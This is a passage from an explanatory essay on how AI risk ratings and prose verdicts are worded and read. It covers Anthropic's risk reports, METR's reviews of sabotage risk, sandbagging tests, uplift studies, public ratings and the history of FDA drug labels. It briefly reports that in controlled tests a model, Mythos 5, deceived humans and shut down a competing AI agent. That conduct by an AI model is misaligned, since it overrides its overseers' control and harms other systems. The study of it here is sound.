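If its confidence falls to 80%, the overall risk becomes

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1.1%.

The arguments are the same and are still probably right, yet the risk is about seven times as high.

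Anthropic may instead have chosen the higher rating as a precaution, as OpenAI did when it rated models High because it could not show they were below that level. In that case, Anthropic's best estimate of the risk might not have changed. An incident that a developer did not expect is evidence about how well it understands its models, so The Next Web draws too sharp a contrast when it concludes that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty and not new evidence.

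In February, Anthropic stated its uncertainty separately from its rating. It called novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and explained that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most. Its August rating for misalignment uses a single word to express both the size of the risk and how unsure Anthropic is about it. If Anthropic later returns to "very low", its models might have become safer, or it might just have better evidence about models that are no less dangerous than before.

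It is also hard to track how doubt carries through the steps of a written argument. One of the main claims in the August report is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four subclaims. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current models' behaviour each make such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and its study of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

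Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 25% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each piece of evidence would bring someone to that figure from a starting point of 50%. The odds are then 1 to 3 for each "unlikely" and 2 to 3 for each "somewhat unlikely". If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

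1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/81,

which is a probability of about 5%. If they all depend on the same assumption, the probability could still be 25%. Even a lexicon that defined every word in the argument would not settle this.

### What METR agreed with

METR's reviews show how specialists read these verdicts, but they are only a handful of reviews by one organisation, not an experiment. METR often sees material that the public does not, and it distinguishes whether a verdict is right from whether the report gives good enough reasons for it.

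METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) begins by restating Anthropic's verdict that the risk is "very low but not negligible." It explains this, in Anthropic's words, as meaning that the models pose no "significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. This makes it clearer which event the verdict covers, but "significant risk" is also undefined.

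In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It had also noticed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident in the verdict because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's original case did not include this evidence.

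The gap was wider in May, when METR reviewed the February verdict on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

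One of METR's main objections was to a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether, after three months of improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 would have a better than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none thought so. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and criticised the small sample and the lack of finer answer options. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% would both have answered no.

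The small sample also limits the result. If 17% of all technical staff believed that the model could do it, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The survey mattered more because one of Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave a clear answer. A score below 0.6 on that test would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

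METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could fully automate it. In the same survey, the median estimate was that the model had doubled productivity. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from faster research to be "very low", but its argument was mostly about full automation, which is a narrower event.

METR and Anthropic thus agreed on the words for partly different reasons, and they may have meant different probabilities. Sherman Kent's colleagues all accepted "a serious possibility" while having odds from 20% to 80% in mind. Neither METR nor Anthropic attached a number to "very low", so readers can't tell whether they differed in the same way.

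Two reviews of the August report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. For the November review of automated research, METR also received extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

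METR therefore accepted the rating word but questioned the fixed category. These positions are consistent, because a developer would want to cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low. The threshold was presumably the doubling in the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic said five days after the review that it had met. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* uses the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which is a fair summary but leaves out METR's point about the threshold.

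### "No evidence", "cannot rule out" and "meaningful uplift"

Some phrases in system cards and risk reports sound more exact than "low" but leave just as much open. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that it saw "no legible evidence of sandbagging attempts" in a version of Opus 4.6 that it had trained to refuse fewer requests. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely the tests were to detect sandbagging. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model was sandbagging. If the tests would catch it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it only twice out of ten, the chance is still about 8%. Anthropic gives some of this context by saying that sandbagging is hard to test for directly in many areas, and that its assessment is mainly a weak form of indirect evidence.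 Quoting only the phrase omits that qualification.

The phrase "cannot rule out" keeps a danger under consideration without indicating how likely it is. OpenAI used it in August 2026 about Critical cyber capability in Astra. The phrase is compatible with either a 2% or a 90% chance that Astra had that capability.

Anthropic has used similar wording for something that looked quite probable. On a set of bioinformatics tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.73, while human experts scored 0.62. Anthropic noted this and then wrote that it was "unable to rule out" that Claude performed at or above the experts' level. A reader who saw only those words might think the model had only come close to the experts' score.

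A developer can make the phrase "rule out" more exact by stating beforehand what result would rule out a danger. In one trial, Anthropic had PhD-level experts try to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Its criterion for ruling out the danger was an average of at least 1.8 critical failures, and the result was 5.6. Critics can dispute the threshold, but they know what Anthropic means by "rule out" in this test.

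"Uplift" is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help, and developers usually ask whether it is "meaningful", as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Anthropic's results from the same year show how much the verdict depends on what counts as "meaningful". Anthropic gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4, both with safeguards removed.

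Opus 4 multiplied scores by about 2.5, and Sonnet 4 by about 1.7. Neither reached 2.8, Anthropic's threshold on this test for requiring ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic still applied those safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. All the participants in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, so a stricter reader might say that nobody produced a plan that would work, even if the increase in scores seems clearly meaningful.

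The verdict also depends on the comparison group. Anthropic compared people who used Claude with people who had the internet of 2025, whereas OpenAI's High level uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. The same model could give meaningful uplift by OpenAI's standard but not by Anthropic's, even if both companies described their results accurately.

### How the press read the August report

Journalists had to summarize Anthropic's August verdict in a sentence or two, and they disagreed about what kind of quantity had gone up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described "very low" risk as a "very low" chance. The security commentator said the rating had moved up in "severity", which usually means how bad an event would be rather than how likely it is. The Next Web called the rating a "number". In Japan, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」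 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported in its headline that Anthropic had raised its assessment by one step, as though the company used a numbered scale.

These choices are understandable, because Anthropic's word fits all of them. Some other statements were further from the source. SiliconANGLE described misalignment as covering "smaller hazards" than the catastrophic harms in another part of the report, but several of Anthropic's main claims about misalignment are explicitly about catastrophic harm. Anthropic had also written in February that sabotage could have nearly as big an impact as the other dangers.

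SiliconANGLE also wrote that Anthropic did not consider the speedup in its research a risk, though Anthropic had called the risk low rather than nonexistent. The experiments in which people associated "improbable" with outcomes that never occur suggest that this mistake is easy to make. The article did report that Anthropic had become less confident that it was below its threshold for AI research.

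Some accounts also gave different reasons for the new rating. Anthropic, as quoted by The Next Web, gave the disclosures about cybersecurity tests as the reason. Axios correctly linked the rating to the cybersecurity incidents. ITmedia put more emphasis on other behaviour in controlled tests, including a case where Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent, and mentioned the cybersecurity results as a further influence.

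OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a machine-written summary in a monitor of AI incidents, states that Anthropic would not release its internal Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Axios reported only that the company had no plan to release it. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, but the summary's title suggests that it also raised a rating for cybersecurity.

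Even the direction of a change can be unclear. The security commentator says the risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose in August, though not above "low", after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, but calls this change a "downgrade" in the same post. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a higher risk is a lower grade on a scale of safety.

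Despite the worse rating, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called Anthropic's report a "moderately positive update overall", assuming the company had not left out the worst. He found some of the new information alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

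## What do studies of readers of AI risk documents show?

The journalists who covered Anthropic's August report had different deadlines and may have read different parts of it, so we can't tell from their articles how much of the confusion came from the wording. Researchers can better isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning readers to different versions of a document and giving everyone the same task. Several teams have done this with documents about AI risk, but those documents covered everyday uses such as supermarket cameras and health chatbots, not models that might help someone build a weapon.

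### Do readers do better with a structured format?

An impact assessment describes who stands to gain or lose from an AI system. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a short card that summarises one. The card lists the system's benefits, its risks and the measures against them, the data it collects, and the accuracy of its models. A coloured bar shows the system's risk level under the European Union's AI Act: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable.

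The researchers invented two systems for a supermarket. One recognises customers' faces at the checkout and counts as high risk, and the other reads number plates in the car park and counts as limited risk. They recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person read the card for one system and a full report on the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email arguing for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

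| Readers | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

These are large differences. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails, on average, than compliance experts who had the report.

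But an email scored 5 if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation, and gave varied arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and mitigations. Those topics are nearly the same as the card's headings, so someone who wrote a sentence about each section would have scored well. The researchers didn't treat either recommendation as the right one, so the scores don't show whether people with the card judged the danger more accurately.

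The card was also shorter, better laid out, and more visual than the report, which covered the same material in more descriptive prose. Length alone can matter. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Vanessa Bracamonte and others in which non-experts found a long model card harder to understand than a short one, although the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Nobody in the supermarket study saw a card without the risk bar, so we can't tell how much the category contributed to the result, if anything.

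The card's development does suggest that a bare code isn't enough. Its first version marked the risk level with a single letter, such as H for high. The team found the letters vague, replaced them with longer abbreviations, and added an explanation of each level below the bar. Even so, one participant complained that a filled-in box was no use without an explanation of what it meant, and asked for the two together. A developer found the card so simple that they suspected something was missing.

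Several of the same researchers also worked on RiskRAG, a program that drafts a risk report for an AI model. It collects risks from the model cards of similar models and from a database of real incidents, ranks them, links them to particular uses and suggests mitigations. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) first tested it on 50 developers, who had to write to their manager asking for approval to use a model in hiring. Each developer did this once with a RiskRAG report and once with the risk sections of an ordinary model card.

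Of the 50 developers, 74% preferred the RiskRAG report. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the model card, and 4.08 for giving clear ways to reduce them, compared with 3.08. They also rated it easier to understand, but that difference was smaller (4.17 against 3.75) and could have been due to chance.

In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media company, for example to describe photographs on its website. They first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a past incident, followed by the risk documents for both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did the task twice, once with RiskRAG reports and once with ordinary cards.

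Three of the researchers scored the explanations that people gave for their choices. Their rater agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 to 0.82. Kappa is the agreement above what chance would produce, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two raters of the supermarket emails agreed 85% of the time, but the paper doesn't correct this for chance. If raters who guessed would agree 25% of the time, the corrected figure, called kappa, would be (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80.

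Developers and designers wrote higher-scoring explanations with RiskRAG. Media professionals did too, but their difference could have been due to chance. The score counted how many risks and mitigations a person mentioned, and the RiskRAG reports listed more of them, so a person who copied from those reports would score higher without necessarily understanding the risks any better. For one of Google's text models, which was not part of the experiment, the original card listed biases in the training data and harmful output, and RiskRAG added invented facts, unsupported languages and malicious use, among other risks.

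Rao and colleagues also report that people became less confident in their choice after reading the risk documents, and that confidence fell further with RiskRAG. They interpret this as a sign of careful thinking. Confidence did fall among developers and media professionals, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of document in how far it fell. Participants had also just read about an incident, such as a program that labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", which could have lowered their confidence whatever they read next.

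The reports may have led a few more readers to change their choice of model than the cards did. Among developers, 82% switched models after reading RiskRAG and 76% after reading the ordinary cards, a difference of two people. The researchers had chosen models to be similar in quality, so switching did not make a developer's choice better or worse.

Some participants preferred the ordinary cards, and said this was because running text explained the risks more fully or because they were used to it. Familiarity could matter to specialists, who may read hundreds of system cards and learn where to look.

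### Does a warning tell readers what to do?

Someone who learns that a system is risky still has to decide when to use it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured people's trust in health chatbots separately from their confidence about when to rely on them. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups.

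The control group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below some sample conversations. The other four groups first went through a series of cards. Each card named and briefly explained a risk, gave an example conversation, and pointed out what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. Two groups read about general risks of language models and two about risks specific to health. One group from each pair also got cards on how language models work and why this leads to errors.

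On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.13 in the control group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work seemed to lower trust slightly further, but this could have been chance. Confidence about when to rely on a chatbot was 3.97 in the control group and 3.85 among card readers. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that confidence would rise, but they found no significant change.

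The participants' comments help explain this. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some inferred things the cards had not claimed. One person, after reading an example in which a chatbot mentioned the user's age, concluded that the chatbot was collecting data without people's knowledge.

The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a health condition. For emotional companionship, they preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards.

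In the control group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards also lowered trust most among people who knew least, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only those who knew more became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. These comparisons were exploratory, and the knowledge test had only two questions, so the results are suggestive at best. If the pattern is real, a risk document might worry beginners without helping them decide when to rely on a chatbot, even if it helps experts do so.

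This experiment provides little evidence about fixed categories and free text. It compared a detailed warning with a very short one, and the people who read the cards also had to rate the importance of each card before moving on. None of the groups had to interpret a category. The team measured how much people trusted chatbots but not how much trust the chatbots deserved, so the 0.4-point fall in trust could be too small or too large.

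It does show that readers can understand a risk without knowing what to do about it, and a coded category only partly solves this. A hospital can learn from OpenAI's "High" rating which safeguards OpenAI must have in place, but not which hospital staff should use the model, or for what.

A favourable label may make readers less careful. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which labels certifying an AI system as trustworthy increased people's trust in it and their intention to use it. In another study they cite, certification made people trust a system more before they had tried it, and made them less vigilant. These labels are closer to coded categories than the chatbot warnings are, but they signal approval, whereas OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 signal danger.

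### What do developers write when nobody requires it?

The text in these experiments was better than most. Rao and colleagues, for example, picked models whose cards had relatively full risk sections. To see what is more usual, many of the same researchers examined every model card on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, describe what they found in July 2024:

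| Model cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Have a section on risks, limitations or similar | 64,116 | 14% |
| Have any real information in that section | 9,668 | 2% |
| Have information not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The researchers found these sections by searching for words such as "bias" and "misuse", so they may have missed risks that developers described under other headings. Still, the large gap between the second and third rows shows that developers don't always write something under a heading they are given. In 52,983 cases, the developer left the standard template unchanged, without answering its request for details of the risks.

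The situation was better in 2022, when there were only 32,111 cards and at least 13% of them had real information about risks. (The paper gives two totals for cards with risk sections that year, and the higher one would make the share 16%.) The researchers suspect that many newer models are modified versions of well-known ones, and that the developers who modify them reuse the original cards' text.

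Developers who did write about risks often described the same ones in different words. Some entries were so vague that they could apply to any model, such as "makes mistakes", "generates confusion" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Others were precise enough to act on. One developer warned about texts longer than 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and another about the marks that compression leaves in image files. Some of the vagueness may come from the method, because the researchers had GPT-4o extract each risk as a short phrase with a verb and an object, which could have removed details.

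Developers also wrote mostly about what the model itself might get wrong. Bias and toxic output made up 44% of the risks they mentioned, and technical failures and limitations 37%. Only 4% concerned deliberate misuse, which accounted for 22% of the harms in a database of real incidents. That database relies on news reports, which probably cover fraud and fake videos more than technical faults, but the gap is wide enough that this may not fully explain it.

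Most of these cards come from small teams and hobbyists, so they aren't a fair sample of what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes. They do show that free text can be left blank when it is optional and few people check it. A compulsory menu of risk levels would have produced an answer on every card. However, a developer who leaves a template blank may also tick "low" without thinking hard, and readers would find that harder to notice than a blank section.

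### Outsiders who turn text into scores

METR responds to Anthropic's risk reports in prose, but other organisations score or grade company documents. Like a developer choosing a category, they have to reduce many pages of evidence to a single mark.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, is one such exercise. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% means that the company partly addresses the criterion with limited information, and 50% means that it addresses the criterion moderately, with important gaps.

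The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%. The raters gave fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will". They were especially critical of how companies define the risk they will accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions.

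According to SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Its account does not include how often the raters agreed before discussing the scores, so their agreement cannot be compared with that of the security specialists who each rated software flaws alone. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could score a passage differently. It publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, in more than 100,000 words, so readers can look up the passage and argument behind any score they doubt.

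Small differences between the totals don't mean much. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by 25/65, or about 0.4 points. Three such changes could reverse the order.

The other well-known exercise is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on the American school scale from A+ to F. Its July edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, of which safety frameworks are only one. The others include current harms, governance and how much information a company shares. Five companies appear in both exercises:

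| Company | SaferAI: framework | Future of Life Institute: frameworks | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

The two organisations rank the companies' frameworks in almost the same order, differing only on Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement is encouraging, but five companies are a small sample, and SaferAI scored versions from 2025 that some companies have since replaced. SaferAI says it scored Meta higher than Google DeepMind because Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, and because Google DeepMind often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

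They differ much more on how good the frameworks are. Someone who reads that Anthropic scored 34% will probably think it failed, while a B- sounds respectable. SaferAI compares AI companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, and describes its standard as aspirational. Neither figure means much to a reader who doesn't know the standard behind it, and the same is true of a developer's own "High".

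The overall grades show range compression too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, though their scores are 0.27 apart. On the usual American scale, a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition. A reader who sees only the letters can't tell whether its score fell a lot or hardly at all. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the leading companies' letters without the scores. It also reported that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh and Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth.

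Outside raters also have trouble with the developers' codes. For its winter 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compared company thresholds with the European Union's code of practice for AI, which asks for clear and measurable ones. It described nearly all the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as qualitative, and found no clear link between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests. xAI did have numerical thresholds, including that a model be dishonest less than half the time in a standard test, but had not tied them to any threat scenario or safeguard. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a model meets a criterion even when it is published.

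Both organisations grade companies rather than the danger of a particular model, and SaferAI assesses only what a company's framework contains. SaferAI points out that a company will therefore score well for good promises even if it ignores them, and badly for a thin document even if its practices are strict. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

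### How to test a category against text directly

None of these studies gave readers the same developer assessment both as a category and as free text. The supermarket card came closest, but it combined a category with a summary and a new layout. A direct test would keep the facts, length and design as similar as possible and change only the form.

A study could start by giving specialists the same evidence about a dozen invented models, such as one that answered 46 of 100 troubleshooting questions. For each model, the specialists would agree on a category from a published scale and write a paragraph in their own words. Each specialist would also privately record how likely they thought the model was to help a novice make a weapon. These estimates would be needed to check whether readers had understood the specialists.

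The researchers would then randomly assign readers to see each assessment in one of four forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Label alone | "Level 2" |
| Label with its criterion | "Level 2: gives a novice meaningful help, or we cannot exclude that it does" |
| Criterion without a label | "The model gives a novice meaningful help, or we cannot exclude that it does" |
| Specialist's own paragraph | Test results, reasons and doubts |

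The second and third forms contain the same information in almost the same words, so any difference in how readers respond to them would come from the label. The first and fourth are closer to what developers publish, but they differ in content as well as form. A study that compared only those two would have the same weakness as the RiskRAG experiments.

Some of the models should fall just inside a category and others near its top, to show whether readers exaggerate the boundaries between categories or overlook differences within them. The set should include models whose tests demonstrated the danger and models for which specialists merely couldn't rule it out. Readers would estimate the probability of harm, say whether the danger had been shown, rank pairs of models, and decide whether to approve each model. The researchers could set an approval rule in advance, such as rejecting any model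 with more than a 5% chance of harm, so that each approval decision would be right or wrong.

The estimates would need two measures: how far the average reader is from the specialists' number (the bias), and how much readers differ from one another (the spread, as a standard deviation). Together they give the typical error:

typical error = √(bias² + spread²).

Suppose the specialists mean 10%. Readers of the label give 25% on average, with a spread of 5 points, and readers of the paragraph give 12%, with a spread of 15. The typical errors are √(15² + 5²) = 15.8 points for the label and √(2² + 15²) = 15.1 for the paragraph. Although the errors are almost equal, the paragraph's is harder to fix because each reader has misunderstood it in their own way. Readers of the label share a mistaken idea of it, which the developer could correct by explaining it better.

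Such a study needn't be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each group. For a difference of 0.3, which is smaller than the effect of the chatbot warnings on trust, that is about 175 per group, or 700 for four groups. Researchers can easily recruit that many members of the public, but not that many regulators or biosecurity specialists, because there are few of them.

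Researchers could need fewer specialists if each one read about different models in different forms, as in the supermarket study. Comparing each person's answers across forms removes some of the variation between people. If a person's answers in two forms have a correlation of 0.5, about 90 people would be enough to compare the forms. People who didn't design the forms should score any written answers, but neither the card team nor the RiskRAG team arranged this.

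## What happened when other fields changed from one form to the other?

An experiment like that would show how people interpret an assessment when researchers ask them to, but not how they use one at work. Fields that have switched between categories and text offer some evidence on this. American drug regulators replaced letter categories with written summaries, and the US government replaced colour-coded terror alerts with written ones. Supermarkets in France tried the opposite, adding colours and letters to food packets that already had a nutrient table.

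### Five letters for drugs in pregnancy

In 1979, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced five letters to describe the use of prescription drugs in pregnancy. Manufacturers had to put one of them in a drug's labelling, which here means the long document of prescribing information for doctors. These were roughly the criteria, as set out in FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), the proposal to abolish the letters:

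| Letter | Evidence of harm to the fetus | Does the letter depend on the drug's benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good studies in pregnant women found none | No |
| B | Animal studies found none and there were no good human studies, or animal studies found some but good human studies didn't | No |
| C | Animal studies found some and there were no good human studies, or there were no studies of either kind | Partly: where animals were harmed, the benefits might still justify use |
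| D | There was evidence of harm in humans | Yes: the benefits might still justify use |
| X | There was evidence of harm in animals or humans | Yes: the risk clearly outweighed any benefit |

The letters in FDA's pregnancy categories for drugs (A, B, C, D and X) look like school grades. At a public hearing in 1997, participants told FDA that the letters gave the false impression that the danger rose steadily from A to X. The differences between A, B and C are mostly about which studies exist, while C, D and X also weigh the risk against the benefit. If two drugs are equally likely to harm a fetus, but one controls severe epilepsy and the other treats mild acne, the epilepsy drug could be a D and the acne drug an X.

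The FDA's pregnancy category C, which held more than 60% of the products with a letter, caused particular trouble because it included both drugs that had harmed animal fetuses and drugs that nobody had tested in pregnant animals. OpenAI's "High" is similarly ambiguous, because OpenAI also applies it as a precaution.

The letters also didn't show how severe or how common the harm was. The labelling was mostly about whether to prescribe a drug. But about half of all pregnancies are unplanned, and a woman who had taken a drug before she knew she was pregnant needed to know what it might already have done, possibly while deciding whether to end the pregnancy.

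The labelling had always contained text as well as a letter, but many doctors made little use of the text. In 2009, a research firm interviewed 54 health care providers for FDA. FDA's final rule, *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014), reports that many of them relied almost exclusively on the letter and often looked it up in another source instead of the labelling.

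### How FDA settled on text

The FDA first looked for better categories. It tested several schemes on drugs whose risks it already knew, but none distinguished between the drugs reliably enough to help doctors. It concluded that the decision was too complex for any category system, because it also depends on how ill the woman is, how well she tolerates the drug and what else she could take.

Good sentences were also hard to write. In 2000, FDA showed midwives and obstetricians six model statements, including one that a drug "may increase the risk" of a certain harm. The participants found words such as "may increase" and "however" too vague to be useful, and thought some of the statements conveyed overlapping degrees of risk. An advisory committee had already told FDA that numbers were more informative than words such as "high" and "low".

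FDA nevertheless proposed in 2008 that manufacturers use "low", "moderate" or "high" when the human evidence was incomplete. Ten commenters strongly objected and one approved. Some argued that these words would lump different drugs together just as the letters had. FDA agreed that the words were subjective and removed them, along with the other standard statements of risk. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (2014) explained that the standard statements had "the same limitations as the letter categories".

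Comments on the letters themselves were more divided. FDA received 11 in favour of abolishing them and 16 in favour of keeping them or adopting another standard scheme. Many of the 16 supported keeping the letters alongside the new text. FDA abolished the letters anyway, and the rule took effect on 30 June 2015.

The new summaries are more structured than most of what AI developers write. Their headings follow a fixed order, with human evidence before animal evidence, and manufacturers must say so when there is no human evidence. They must also give the usual rates of birth defects and miscarriage in the United States. If a drug raises the risk of a particular defect, the manufacturer must compare the defect's rate among women who took the drug with its rate among women who have the same illness but didn't take it. For example, it might report a defect in 30 of 1,000 exposed babies, compared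 with 20 of 1,000 babies whose mothers had untreated epilepsy. If the rate for untreated women isn't available, the manufacturer must use the rate in the general population instead.

For drugs that FDA approved before 30 June 2001, manufacturers had to remove the letter within three years but didn't have to write a new summary. FDA estimated that the whole change would cost $67 million to $78 million over ten years. It couldn't estimate the benefit because it had no information about how better labelling would affect doctors' decisions or patients' health.

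### What prescribers did without the letters

*The effect of removing pregnancy drug category labeling* (MDedge, 2018) describes an experiment that tested this soon after the rule took effect. Between October 2015 and May 2016, researchers surveyed doctors at two New York medical centres and two specialist conferences. Each doctor read about four pregnant women and a drug that the FDA had approved for each woman's condition. All the doctors saw detailed information in the new format, and some, chosen at random, also saw the old letter. The doctors then estimated how likely they would be to prescribe each drug.

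The 162 respondents were more willing to prescribe when they saw the letter, whether it was A, B, C or D (the survey left out X), but the difference was statistically significant only for B and C. Both groups of doctors had the same detailed text, so the letter itself affected their decisions. Studies of AI documents lack this kind of comparison, in which only the label differs.

It is harder to say which group decided better. The researchers worried that the new text might be ambiguous and that women would have less access to medication. FDA warns that leaving an illness untreated is often more dangerous for the fetus than the drug. But a doctor might also take a C as reassurance about a drug that nobody had tested. The survey measured doctors' intentions in invented cases, so it can't show whether mothers or babies were better off. The respondents had also just lost a 36-year-old system,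 and their caution might have faded as they got used to the text.

Three years after the change, many specialists had not adopted the new format. In 2018, FDA and the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology sent a survey to 1,500 of the academy's members, and 184 (12%) replied. *Are Clinicians Using the PLLR to Guide Prescribing During Pregnancy?*, from the MGH Center for Women's Mental Health, reports that only 46% of respondents knew that written summaries had replaced the letters, and 95% still used the letters. About half found the summaries too detailed or too unclear for regular use. Because so few people replied, the figures may not represent allergists in general. Some older drugs may also still have had their letters, because the deadline for removing them was in mid-2018.

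The FDA's own advisory committee on risk communication also criticised the language of pregnancy labels, calling it ambiguous, complex and not useful to prescribers, according to Pink Sheet's *Pregnancy Labeling Needs Clearer, More Consistent Language, US FDA Panel Says*. The committee recommended more consistent wording, and graphics or rating scales to show how strong the evidence was. A rating scale would make explicit that it was grading the evidence, which the letters A to C had mostly done without doctors realising it.

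In some ways, text should work better for drugs than for AI. Manufacturers and FDA reviewers decide together what a drug's labelling says, whereas an AI developer writes its own system card. Birth defects are also common enough that researchers can compare their rates with and without a drug, but nobody can do this for pandemics that AI helped to cause. And evidence about a drug can build up for decades, while AI developers often replace a model within months.

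### Five colours for the threat of terrorism

The US government introduced its colour-coded alerts in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. The levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Saturday Night Live soon parodied them with a scale of off-white, cream, putty, bone and natural, according to the security blog Security Debrief.

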